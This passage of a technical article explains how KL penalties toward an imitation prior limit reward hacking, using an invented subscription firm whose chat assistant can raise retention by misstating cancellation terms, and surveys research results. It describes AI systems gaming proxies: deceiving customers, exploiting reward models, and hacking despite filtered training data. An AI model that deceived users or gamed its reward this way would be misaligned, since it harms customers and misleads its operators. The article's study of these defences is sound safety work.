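# Imitation priors as a defence against reward hacking in policies that optimise a business metric

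## Business metrics, proxies and imitation

An imitation prior is a model that engineers have trained to reproduce behaviour they already trust. When they train a second model to raise some score, they subtract a penalty that grows as its behaviour departs from the prior's. The technique comes from control theory, and its most familiar use today is in training chatbots. It matters to any firm that lets a trained system optimise a business metric such as clicks, reactions or prevented cancellations, because the metric is only a proxy for what the firm wants, and there are often ways to raise it that the firm would not approve of.

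A *policy* is a rule, usually a trained model, that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a chat assistant, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts and receives a number, the *proxy reward*, and the training algorithm makes the actions that scored well more probable. The *true objective* is what the operator wants, which nobody can write down as a formula or measure after every conversation.

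Sometimes the metric itself can't be measured soon enough to train on. A firm learns whether a customer stayed only weeks after the chat, so it may train a *reward model*, which reads a conversation and predicts the score it would get from later outcomes (or human raters). A policy trained on those predictions is optimising a proxy for a proxy, because the reward model can mispredict the metric, which may itself be a poor measure of what the firm wants.

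### An invented subscription firm

In this example, which uses an invented firm and invented numbers, customers write to a chat assistant to cancel a subscription. The firm scores the assistant on how many cancellations it averts, and has years of logs from trained staff who handled the same kind of request. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that there are only four possible replies and that the reference probability of each is how often the staff used it.

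| Reply | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Offer a discount | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hand over to a person | 0.099 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Misstate the cancellation terms | 0.001 | 0.95 | −1 |

The proxy reward is the share of customers who stay after receiving a given reply. The true value is what the reply is worth after accounting for refunds, complaints and lost trust. The two figures match for the three honest replies. The fourth reply leads customers to believe wrongly that they cannot leave before spring. Nearly all of them stay, so it has the highest proxy reward, but its true value is by far the lowest.

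The staff's habits yield an average proxy reward of 0.451 and an average true value of 0.449. A policy that always offers a discount gets 0.60 on both, so its higher proxy reward reflects a real improvement. A policy that always misstates the terms gets the highest available proxy reward, 0.95, but a true value of −1.

### Over-optimisation and overfitting

If the firm trained on the proxy alone, the assistant would probably pass through something like both of those policies. At first, it would replace other replies with discounts, and the average proxy and average true value would both rise. Later, it would replace the discounts with misstatements, and the proxy would keep rising while the true value fell. *Over-optimisation* refers to this later stage of training.

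Over-optimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting. Lambert's chapter *Over Optimization*, from his book on training language models from human feedback, distinguishes them by what the diverging curves measure. In overfitting, both curves measure the same task, and the model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. In over-optimisation, the model gets better at the proxy even on new examples, but the proxy is not quite the right quantity to measure. His examples are long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and rare words that a model repeats because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores.

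Testing on held-out data, the usual guard against overfitting, would not reveal the problem in the invented firm. The policy would pass easily, because a customer who has heard false terms stays whether or not her conversation was in the training set. Adding more customers of the same kind, scored in the same way, would give the same result.

### Imitation and KL divergence

The firm also has logs of how its staff behaved. *Behaviour cloning* turns these logs into a policy by ordinary supervised training. For each recorded situation, the training algorithm adjusts the model to give more probability to the reply that the staff member sent. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the clone gives each reply, including the bad ones, about the same probability as the staff did. If one logged reply in a thousand misstates the terms, about one in a thousand of the clone's replies will too.

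A *reference policy*, written π_ref, is whatever fixed or slowly changing policy the penalty is measured from, and an imitation prior is a reference policy that came from cloning. The usual measure of departure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a) × ln[π(a) / π_ref(a)]

The sum runs over the possible actions a. It is the average log ratio of each action's probability under the new policy π to its probability under the reference, weighted by how often π takes that action. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

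In a simplified example, an assistant has only two replies, solving and discounting. The reference policy solves nine times in ten, and the new policy chooses each reply half the time. Solving contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or −0.294, to the KL divergence of the new policy from the reference. Discounting contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.805, for a total of 0.511 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.368 nats, so their order matters and KL is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

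A *KL penalty* subtracts β times this number from the proxy reward, where β is a strength the engineers choose. With the rewards in the table, moving from one discount in ten to five in ten raises the average proxy reward by 0.08. The penalty for the full move is 0.102 at β = 0.2, so the penalised score falls, but only 0.051 at β = 0.1, so the score rises.

Cloning and penalising use the divergence in opposite directions, as Lambert shows algebraically in *Lecture 10*. Cloning minimises the model's divergence from the data, averaged over the data, so the clone has to cover everything the staff did. The penalty averages over what the new policy does, so it penalises the policy heavily for doing what the staff hardly ever did and only lightly for giving up what they did fairly often. In the four-reply example, a policy that always misstates the terms has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the reference.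 A policy that stops handing customers to a person, and otherwise keeps the staff's proportions, has a divergence of only 0.10 nats. The penalty may therefore not preserve handovers that a firm values for their own sake.

### A definition of reward hacking

Reward hacking is easier to recognise than to define. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) opens with a well-known case from a boat-racing game, in which the trained boat repeatedly crashes into a wall to collect points and never finishes a lap. Everyone agrees that this is reward hacking. But if a firm trained its assistant on the exact negative of what it wanted, nobody would call the dreadful outcome hacking, because the score was never a plausible proxy. A policy also does not count as a hack merely because it turns out mediocre. A definition therefore has to specify what makes a proxy reasonable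 and how bad the outcome must be.

Earlier attempts had trouble with the first of these. Skalse and colleagues (2022) looked for proxies that no optimisation could hack and found essentially none except rescaled versions of the true reward. Another line of work assumes that the proxy differs from the true reward by at most a constant, but in realistic cases the gap can be arbitrarily large in some situations.

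Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, settle both matters with a reference policy, which they call the base policy. Their thought is that a designer picks a proxy with some ordinary run of behaviour in mind, and that the proxy works for that behaviour. So they require the proxy and the true reward to correlate over the situations and actions that the reference policy visits:

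r = average under π_ref of [(proxy − mean proxy) / σ_proxy] × [(true − mean true) / σ_true], with r > 0

Here σ is a standard deviation, and the means and standard deviations are also those under the reference policy. The weights in the average are the reference policy's *occupancy measure*, or how often it visits each pair of situation and action over a whole episode. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

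In one of their traffic simulations, a few automated cars steer the flow among many human drivers. The true objective is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speed usually goes with shorter commutes. But optimising speed produced automated cars that blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely and average speed rose while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop for good on a ramp, so the correlation was based on driving that didn't include this behaviour.

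The invented firm fits the definition. Each conversation involves a single choice, so the occupancy measure is the column of reference probabilities. The covariance of proxy and true value is 0.00975, and their standard deviations are 0.1036 and 0.1122, which gives a correlation of about 0.84. By most standards, a proxy with that correlation is an excellent business metric. The policy that maximises it has a true value of −1, compared with 0.449 for the staff's policy, so it is a reward hack.

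The proxy's correlation with the true value is as high as 0.84 because the staff rarely misstate the terms. It would be exactly 1 if they never did, and 0.16 if they did so in one reply out of a hundred, with the extra misstatements replacing solved problems. A real firm has no record of the true values and would have to estimate the correlation by auditing conversations. An audit of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing no misstatement, in which case the auditors would report a correlation of 1.

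Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) make this point more generally in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. The definition lets proxy and true reward diverge without limit wherever the reference policy does not go, and hard optimisation is likely to reach those places. This is not really an objection to the definition, which aims to describe that failure, but it does mean that a high correlation in the logs is weak evidence about a policy that goes outside them. The natural response is to stay near the reference, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee of that kind for one measure of nearness.

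The threshold is a more debatable choice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. In the example, suppose the assistant offers a discount to 91% of customers and misstates the terms to the other 9%. Its average true value is 0.456, slightly above the staff's, so by the definition this is not hacking, even though the assistant deceives customers at ninety times the old rate. Because the definition compares averages, a firm that regards some replies as never acceptable needs a separate rule for them.

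### Where the method came from

KL control, the branch of control theory behind the penalty, studies an agent that maximises a reward but is penalised for departing from a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, froze a copy as the prior, and trained a second network to follow rules of music theory without straying far from the copy. Their objective was reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence, so c plays the role of β. In the original network's output, 63% of notes were in overlong repetitions. The second network reduced that to nearly zero, and listeners preferred its melodies. When a network was trained on the rules alone, the prior gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, the same as for notes chosen at random from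 the 38 options.

Their second experiment, in which the model wrote the chemical formulas of drug-like molecules, went less well. During development, the model exploited the reward by repeatedly producing a single nitrogen atom, or by producing long chains of carbon. Jaques and colleagues added penalties to the reward by hand, but the finished model still favoured simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and its average on a standard index of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. They point out that carbon was highly probable under the prior. Staying close to the prior therefore did not prevent this shortcut.

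The early study closest to a business metric is *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019), which rewarded a chatbot mostly for signs of user engagement: positive sentiment, longer conversations, more words typed and laughter. A smaller part of the reward was for asking questions. Without a KL penalty, the trained bot asked a question at every turn and filled every message to the maximum length with near-nonsense. With the penalty, it wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful, and users rated it higher (14.7 points against 11.9, summed over five seven-point scales). According to a footnote, the KL-controlled bots drew more of the rewarded reactions from users than the prior itself did but got no better ratings for quality, so the penalty had not made engagement a good measure of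 conversation.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to large language models and credited both of those papers for it. People picked the best of four continuations of a text, and a reward model learned to predict their picks. Reinforcement learning then tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to maximise the predicted score minus β ln(π/ρ), where π is the policy being tuned and ρ is the original model. That last term, averaged over the policy's outputs, is the KL penalty. The paper says the penalty keeps the outputs varied, keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and supplies coherence, which the raters had not been asked to judge. Raters preferred the continuations of a model tuned with 5,000 comparisons to the original's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description.

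In the summarisation task, raters preferred the tuned model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but the model was copying whole sentences from the posts. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the reward model had learned the raters' shortcut, and the policy learned to exploit it despite a KL penalty.

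The penalty became standard in training from human feedback, but it is no longer universal. Lambert reports that the recipes for two recent language models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, leave it out. He connects its shrinking role with rewards that a program can verify, such as whether an answer is correct, which he considers much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. Averted cancellations resemble these rewards in that a firm can count them exactly, but the count doesn't show why customers stayed, and the argument for a penalty in the invented firm depends on that gap.

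## What a KL penalty does to a policy

When engineers train with a KL penalty, they look for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible in each situation:

E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Here y is a possible action, such as a whole reply to a customer, r(y) is its proxy reward, and E_π is the average over actions drawn from π. The problem has an exact one-line solution, and much of what a penalty can and can't do follows from it.

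### Deriving the best policy

First write out the KL divergence and take −β outside the sum:

−β Σ π(y) × { ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)] − r(y)/β }

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the two terms in the braces combine into one logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) × ln[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The denominator would be a policy, except that its values don't sum to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

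Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Replacing the denominator by Z π*(y) turns the whole objective into

β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the only policy that maximises the objective. Dymetman (2026) gives essentially this proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the same identity as the gap between a trained policy's score and the best possible score, which is exactly β times the policy's divergence from π*.

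The formula needs Z to be finite, but Z can be infinite if the proxy's errors have very heavy tails. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* that the reference must stay fixed during training and that the KL penalty must be the only extra term in the objective. Some papers multiply the reward by β instead of the penalty, so a large β in those papers means a weak penalty.

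To see what each factor does, compare two actions a and b. Z cancels, and the odds between them are

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β)

The reference sets the starting odds between two replies, and the difference in their rewards determines a multiplier on those odds. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, and halving β squares the multiplier. A reply with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability whatever its reward. If the invented firm's staff had never misstated the cancellation terms, and the clone had learned this perfectly, the assistant would not start misstating them at any positive β. Real clones don't rule out misstatements completely, because the final layer of a neural network normally gives every reply some positive probability.

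### The cancellation example at four strengths

The table applies the formula to the firm's four replies. Each row describes the best policy at that β, which the training algorithm may fail to find.

| Penalty | Discounts | Misstatements | Proxy reward | True value | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30% | 0.1% | 0.451 | 0.449 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 35% | 0.16% | 0.462 | 0.459 | 0.006 |
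| β = 0.2 | 55% | 1.0% | 0.511 | 0.491 | 0.156 |
| β = 0.1 | 72% | 7.9% | 0.585 | 0.431 | 0.72 |
| β = 0.05 | 21% | 78% | 0.871 | −0.648 | 5.1 |

As β falls, the proxy reward keeps rising, but the true value rises and then collapses, because discounts and misstatements start from very different odds. The staff offered one discount for every two problems they solved, and a discount scores 0.2 higher than a solution. At β = 0.2, that difference multiplies the odds of a discount by e, or about 2.7, which makes discounts more common than solutions. Misstatements start at one for every 300 discounts but score 0.35 higher than a discount. At β = 0.2, their odds are multiplied by about 6, which leaves one misstatement for every 52 discounts. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is 33, and there is one misstatement for every nine discounts. At β = 0.05, it is nearly 1,100, and misstatements outnumber discounts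 by almost four to one.

A strong penalty allows the improvement that needs only a small change of habit, and a weak one also allows the hack. The true value peaks at about 0.493, near β = 0.17, when 1.6% of replies misstate the terms. As 1/β grows, the average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy reward *under the current policy*, so the true value peaks where that covariance is zero. Under the staff's habits, the proxy and the true value have a correlation of 0.84, so the true value rises at first. The correlation falls to zero at the peak and to −0.66 at β = 0.1.

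Making the bad reply rarer in the reference helps less than one might hope. With one misstatement in a thousand, misstatements overtake discounts once β falls below 0.061. With one in a million, they do so below 0.028. A thousandfold improvement in the staff's conduct lets the firm roughly halve β, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. (The chi-squared divergence, which averages squared ratios, is much harsher on such changes.)

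The condition that the reference stay fixed also matters. Suppose the firm trains at β = 0.2, adopts the result as its new reference, and trains again at the same β. The exponents add, so the second policy is the one in the β = 0.1 row. After four rounds, the policy is the one in the last row, with 78% misstatements, although the penalty used in each round looked safe.

### A penalty and a budget

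Engineers can fix a budget Δ instead of choosing β, and look for the policy with the highest average reward subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ Δ. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the solution is the same exponential reweighting of the reference, with a strength that depends on the budget. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the same form and works it out for sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before.

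The policy that is best for a given β is also the best within a KL budget of Δ, where Δ is that policy's divergence from the reference. Any other policy with a divergence of Δ or less has no larger a penalty, so if it also had a higher reward, it would have a higher penalised score than the best policy, which is impossible. The last column of the table gives the budget for each β, so β = 0.2 corresponds to a budget of 0.156 nats. Conversely, each budget up to 6.9 nats corresponds to one β. A policy that misstates the terms every time has a divergence of 6.9 nats, so a larger budget would have no effect.

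Yang and colleagues also show that if a policy stays within the KL budget and earns within ε of the best reward, its divergence from the optimum is at most ε/β. For the firm at β = 0.2, a policy that meets these conditions with ε = 0.01 is at most 0.05 nats from the optimum, whatever algorithm produced it. Policies within that distance can still differ in whether they make misstatements. At this penalty strength, the firm could forbid misstatements entirely, keep everything else in its optimal proportions, and lose only 0.005 of proxy reward. The resulting policy would be 0.01 nats from the optimum.

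The two forms differ slightly when there are many situations. A single β across all conversations corresponds to a budget on the *average* divergence, and the policy will diverge most where the rewards differ most. Yang and colleagues set a budget for each prompt, which amounts to a different β for each one. Dymetman calculates how much the starting point matters when the reward is pass or fail. To reach a 90% pass rate, a model that starts at 10% needs β = 0.228 and moves 1.76 nats from its reference. One that starts at 50% needs β = 0.455 and moves 0.37 nats. He concludes that a target pass rate is easier to interpret than β. That seems right for pass-or-fail tasks, but a firm can set such a target only if it wants more passes on the proxy.

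### The penalty as Bayesian inference

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability given evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior.

Evidence of this kind should be a probability, and subtracting the highest reward, 0.95, from every reward keeps exp((r − 0.95)/β) at or below 1. Suppose a supervisor at the firm reads replies drawn at random from those the staff would normally write, and accepts each with that probability. The accepted replies then have exactly the proportions of π*. At β = 0.2 she accepts every misstatement, 17% of discounts, 6% of solved problems and 4% of handovers. Misstatements still make up only 1% of the accepted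 replies, because staff so rarely write them. At β = 0.05 she accepts fewer than one discount in a thousand, and misstatements make up most of the accepted replies.

A firm could in principle run its assistant this way, by drawing replies from the clone and discarding the unstamped ones. Training does the same job approximately. Korbak and colleagues start from the logarithm of the probability that a random draw earns a stamp. At β = 1 a standard inequality shows that, for any policy π, this logarithm is at least

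E_π[r] − KL(π‖π_ref)

which is the penalised objective. Pushing up a lower bound of this kind is called variational inference, and statisticians use it when they cannot compute a posterior directly. A language model is such a case, since Z is a sum over every possible text.

This reading explains why the penalty belongs in the objective. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues stress that this does not result from poor exploration or a faulty reward. A language model that could write only its single best text would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite losses of fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks.

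The argument is weaker for a business policy. If the firm could remove misstatements from the policy's options, a policy that always chose discounts would have the highest true value, 0.60, and the firm should want it. A firm whose policy picks actions rather than generating varied text needs the penalty mainly because its reward is wrong somewhere, which is not the reason Korbak and colleagues emphasise.

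How the collapse happens depends on whether the outcomes' rewards differ. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows that under idealised learning without a correction, the log-odds between two outcomes move in proportion to the difference in their rewards. If so, training for longer without a penalty has the same effect as a smaller β. An unpenalised run passes through the rows of the table in order and continues to a policy that only misstates, whereas a run with a penalty can settle before that point.

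Dymetman points out that, without a penalty, a model that always gives one top-reward output scores as well as a model that gives all of them. Any positive β breaks the tie in favour of the policy that keeps the reference's relative odds among those outputs. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville tested this in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), using 100 actions, of which two separate blocks of 25 earned the reward. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm kept both blocks in use at every positive β. In a simplified model with no reference term, *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) finds that whichever correct answer starts out most probable eventually gets all the probability. This conflicts with the idealisation of Sinha and colleagues, in which tied outcomes would keep their odds, so the result evidently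 depends on the details of the learning rule.

A more practical worry is that a weak penalty amplifies small differences in reward. A reward gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer by 1.05 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 0.01, so a slight majority among the people who rated the training data can become a near-uniform preference in the policy. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained language models towards one side of questions on which cultures differ, such as individualism against collectivism. After the same number of training steps, models trained with a weaker penalty were harder to steer towards the opposite view by explicit instruction. Much of this drop in steerability occurred because the models no longer correctly identified which answer expressed the requested view.

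Korbak and colleagues see a further advantage in separating the choice of which behaviour to aim at from the choice of how to reach it. The misstatements in the last row of the table come from the choice of target behaviour, so a better optimiser would only produce them more reliably.

Dymetman gives an example of the second fault. The task is to write three symbols, each chosen from a set of three, so that the first and last match. Nine sequences are correct. The model picks each symbol based only on the one before, so it cannot represent the optimal policy. At β = 0.2 the trained model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. The same model could represent other policies much closer to the reference's mix of correct sequences. Dymetman presents this as an illustration of a tendency and does not claim a general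 theorem, but it shows that a penalty with a small β can fail to preserve variety even when, according to the formula, it should.

If the reference gives every action some probability, the formula ensures that the optimum does too, but that probability can be very small. In the firm's last row, only about one reply in 5,700 is a handover. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) infers from the nonzero probabilities that the model cannot collapse, which does not follow.

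Korbak and colleagues admit that the Bayesian view offers little help with choosing settings such as β, and that it doesn't yet explain why reward grows roughly with the square root of the divergence throughout training. The formula does imply this relationship when the divergence is small. In the example, the square-root rule predicts a gain in proxy reward of 0.058 at β = 0.2, and the exact gain is 0.060. It is harder to explain why the relationship should last through a long training run.

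### Harmful and useful rarities

In the Bayesian reading, a low prior is just a statement that the staff seldom did something. Another way to write the objective makes plain what happens when training treats that as a reason against it:

E_π[r + β ln π_ref] + β × entropy of π

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. The rest is the average reward plus a term that penalises each action more heavily the less likely it is under the reference policy. *Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) interprets this term as an estimate of the reward that the reference policy was pursuing. At β = 0.2 the penalty is 0.24 for a discount and 1.38 for a misstatement, which is why the hack stays rare.

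But at β = 0.2 the penalty would be 1.38 for *any* reply that the staff gave once in a thousand conversations. Suppose the rare reply had been an offer to pause the subscription for three months, which kept 95% of customers and left them happy, for a true value of 0.95. Every number in the table would be the same except the true value, and the assistant would offer the best available reply only 1% of the time. The policy gives the same probability to any two replies with the same reference probability and the same proxy reward, so no choice of β can admit one and exclude the other.

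*SAGE* (2026) describes the same drawback in language models trained on problems with checkable answers. Because the update multiplies the reference's probabilities, solutions that are unlikely under the reference tend to stay unlikely, so training is more stable but explores less.

An overconfident clone makes this worse because it increases the penalty for any change, including improvements. For two bell-curve policies of equal spread, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the squared spread, so reducing both spreads to a tenth makes the penalty for the same shift a hundred times larger. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports an experiment in which a clone's average action was fixed at a level that earned 60% of the best performance while its spread was reduced. As the spread approached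 zero, the KL terms and training gradients exploded, training became unstable, and the learner's returns fell.

How often the reference policy takes an action is also an imperfect guide to how much that action serves the policy's purpose. Wang and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on a basic locomotion task, then added a reward for speed in a second direction, with a KL penalty for departing from the original policy. The new reward rose from 294 to 3,651, but the reward for the original task fell from 4,581 to 369, and the total fell too. When they weighted the two parts of the KL penalty separately (the entropy term and the penalty on actions that were unlikely under the original policy), the total rose to 5,568. With a one-legged robot, both methods scored lower than the original policy. Results varied a good deal between runs, so the comparison of methods is tentative, but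 the four-legged robot's results still illustrate that a policy trained with a KL penalty can largely lose the purpose of its original behaviour.

A firm that knows which rare behaviour is harmful can build that knowledge into the objective. The bluntest method, which Korbak and colleagues mention, gives texts that break a rule zero probability and leaves the others in their original proportions. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses a graded penalty. A separate model estimates the harm in each reply, and the optimal policy reweights the reference by reward minus a multiple of the estimated harm. Suppose this penalty takes 0.5 off the score of a misstatement in the firm's case. At β = 0.05, the share of misstatements then falls from 78% to 0.016%, and the true value rises from −0.648 to 0.592. If the menu also included the offer to pause, the assistant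 would now make that offer in about 78% of conversations. This works only if someone has thought of misstated terms as a possible harm and built a model that can recognise them.

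## Choosing the behaviour to imitate

Every figure in the cancellation example depends on the reference probabilities, which the firm can partly choose. It could clone all of its logged conversations, or only those of its best staff. It could also pay people to write example replies, or skip the cloning and use a general-purpose language model as the reference.

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) observes that training from human preferences almost always uses the initial fine-tuned model as the reference, and argues that the field has overlooked the question of which model to use. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which engineers fine-tune a model on high-quality examples of the task, then use it both as the starting point for reinforcement learning and as the reference. A starting point has to produce good replies often enough for training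 to find and reinforce them. A reference also has to make bad replies rare, because a KL penalty discourages only replies that are rare under the reference.

### Four candidates

The complete log offers the most data and the widest range of behaviour. It covers the requests customers bring, including unusual ones, and contains good replies that nobody would have thought to write down. The definition of reward hacking is another reason to use it, because the log records the conversations in which the metric correlated with good service. But the log also contains mistakes, shortcuts and terms that no longer apply, and a good clone reproduces them.

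Cloning only the experts should remove much of this, provided that the firm can tell who they are. Ranking staff by cancellations averted, the obvious method, can select people who misstate the terms. Suppose that one of a firm's fifty employees misstates the terms in half of her conversations and the others never do. She averts about 70% of cancellations and they avert about 45%, so she ranks first. If the firm clones its top five performers, and each handled the same number of customers, the clone misstates the terms in one reply out of ten. Having a supervisor choose the experts by reading their conversations would avoid this, but it would take a lot of reading.

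With written demonstrations, someone can check every reply before training, and the writers can cover situations missing from the logs. The main drawback is cost, which limits the number of examples. A model cloned from a few hundred tidy replies may also assign too little probability to other replies, and using it as the reference then penalises improvements along with other departures from the demonstrations.

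The last candidate is an instruction-tuned language model, which its developer has already trained to follow requests. It has none of the staff's bad habits, and some evidence suggests that such models make reasonable references in this respect. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained a range of models on a proxy reward, used the true reward only to measure hacking, and concluded that most off-the-shelf models have no strong tendency to hack and can benefit from training even on an imperfect proxy. But a general model doesn't know the invented firm's cancellation terms. It will sometimes guess, and some of the wrong guesses will keep customers from leaving. Reinforcement learning would then amplify those guesses just as it amplifies a dishonest employee's statements.

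A firm can use more than one reference. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) studies training that penalises divergence from several references at once. If the penalty is an equal-weighted average of the KL divergences from two references, the optimal policy is the same as for a single reference built from the geometric mean of their probabilities. Suppose the staff misstate the terms once in a hundred replies, and a general model that has the terms in front of it does so once in a million. If they otherwise behave alike, the combined reference misstates them about once in ten thousand. The geometric mean also lowers the probability of a good reply that only one reference is likely to give, so an unusual but excellent offer in the staff's logs would become rarer too.

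### Contaminated logs

Suppose that misstatements make up 1% of the firm's logs instead of 0.1%, and handovers 9%, with the other replies unchanged. The clone's true value is only slightly lower than before, at 0.437. At β = 0.2, the formula for the best policy gives:

| Reply | Reference probability | exp(r/0.2) | Product | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 0.60 | 7.39 | 4.43 | 36.9% |
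| Offer a discount | 0.30 | 20.1 | 6.03 | 50.1% |
| Hand over to a person | 0.09 | 4.48 | 0.40 | 3.4% |
| Misstate the terms | 0.01 | 115.6 | 1.16 | 9.6% |

Misstatements rise to 9.6% of replies, and the true value falls to 0.362. The proxy reward, which is all the firm can see, rises from 0.457 to 0.550, a bigger gain than with the cleaner logs. A stronger penalty would prevent the loss but leave little gain. The highest true value at any β is 0.438, near β = 1.2, so with these logs the firm might as well deploy the clone without reinforcement learning.

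The natural remedy is to filter the logs, but how much this helps depends on what the filter selects for. A common filter keeps the outputs that scored well. This works in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) notes that fine-tuning a model on its own correct outputs often performs nearly as well as stronger reinforcement-learning methods. Advertising systems have used similar selection with business metrics. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023), a survey, describes one project that paired ads from the same group whose click-through rates differed by more than 10%, with the lower-rate ad as the training input and the higher-rate ad as the target. Another project used a quality score to give low-quality ads less weight in the imitation loss.

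Filtering on the firm's own metric carries the metric's errors into the reference. Keeping only the conversations in which the customer stayed weights each reply by its proxy reward, which raises misstatements from 1% of the contaminated logs to 2.1%. A reviewer who checks each reply against the actual terms lowers that share instead. The table assumes that she catches nine out of ten misstatements and removes nothing else.

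| Logs behind the clone | Misstatements, clone | Misstatements, trained | True value, clone | True value, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.449 | 0.491 |
| Contaminated | 1.0% | 9.6% | 0.437 | 0.362 |
| Contaminated, customer stayed | 2.1% | 16.6% | 0.444 | 0.275 |
| Contaminated, reviewed | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.450 | 0.491 |

Before training, the clone built from customers who stayed is better than the unfiltered clone (0.444 against 0.437), because the filter selects for discounts as well as misstatements. After training it is much worse, so a firm that compared the two clones before training would choose the wrong one, even if it knew the true values exactly.

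The review needs to cover most of the log, because a tenfold change in contamination changes the trained policy's misstatements nearly tenfold. It also needs to check for misstatements specifically, because a filter that drops whatever seems unusual would remove them along with rare, excellent replies, such as an offer to pause the subscription.

*Countdown-Code* gives experimental evidence that small amounts of contamination matter. Its models first imitated 2,000 examples, with hacks substituted for 5%, 10% or 20% of the clean ones, and were then trained with the proxy reward. Even the 100 hacks in the 5% set were enough to start most of the models hacking, although the hacking began later and peaked lower in one small model, Qwen2.5-3B. All three levels are well above the 1% in the invented logs, so the experiment doesn't identify a safe level.

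Removing every visible hack may not make the data safe. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a blog post by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, describes a model that hacked more after being trained on answers that had all passed a check for hacking. A model had written those answers under a prompt that encouraged hacking, and the experimenters then left the prompt out of the training data. Some of its influence evidently survived in the reasoning that preceded the answers. According to an update to the post, the model mentioned a test case in half of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and identified one of the tests as incorrect in 20%. The set-up is artificial, but the result suggests that a firm that knows an employee games the metric should consider dropping all of her conversations, not just the ones in which a reviewer catches her.

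### Training the imitator and checking its coverage

Training the clone is ordinary supervised learning, though bids and other numerical actions need different losses. The harder part is deciding when the clone is good enough and which checkpoint to keep.

The usual check is cross-entropy, the average of −ln π(y|x) over held-out conversations, where x is the situation and y the logged reply. It is an average, and a clone can do well on average while losing some part of the staff's behaviour. Chen and Huang's group propose a measure that looks at that part directly. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define the *coverage profile* of a model π̂ for a target policy π as

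Cov_N(π‖π̂) = probability, for y drawn from π, that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N

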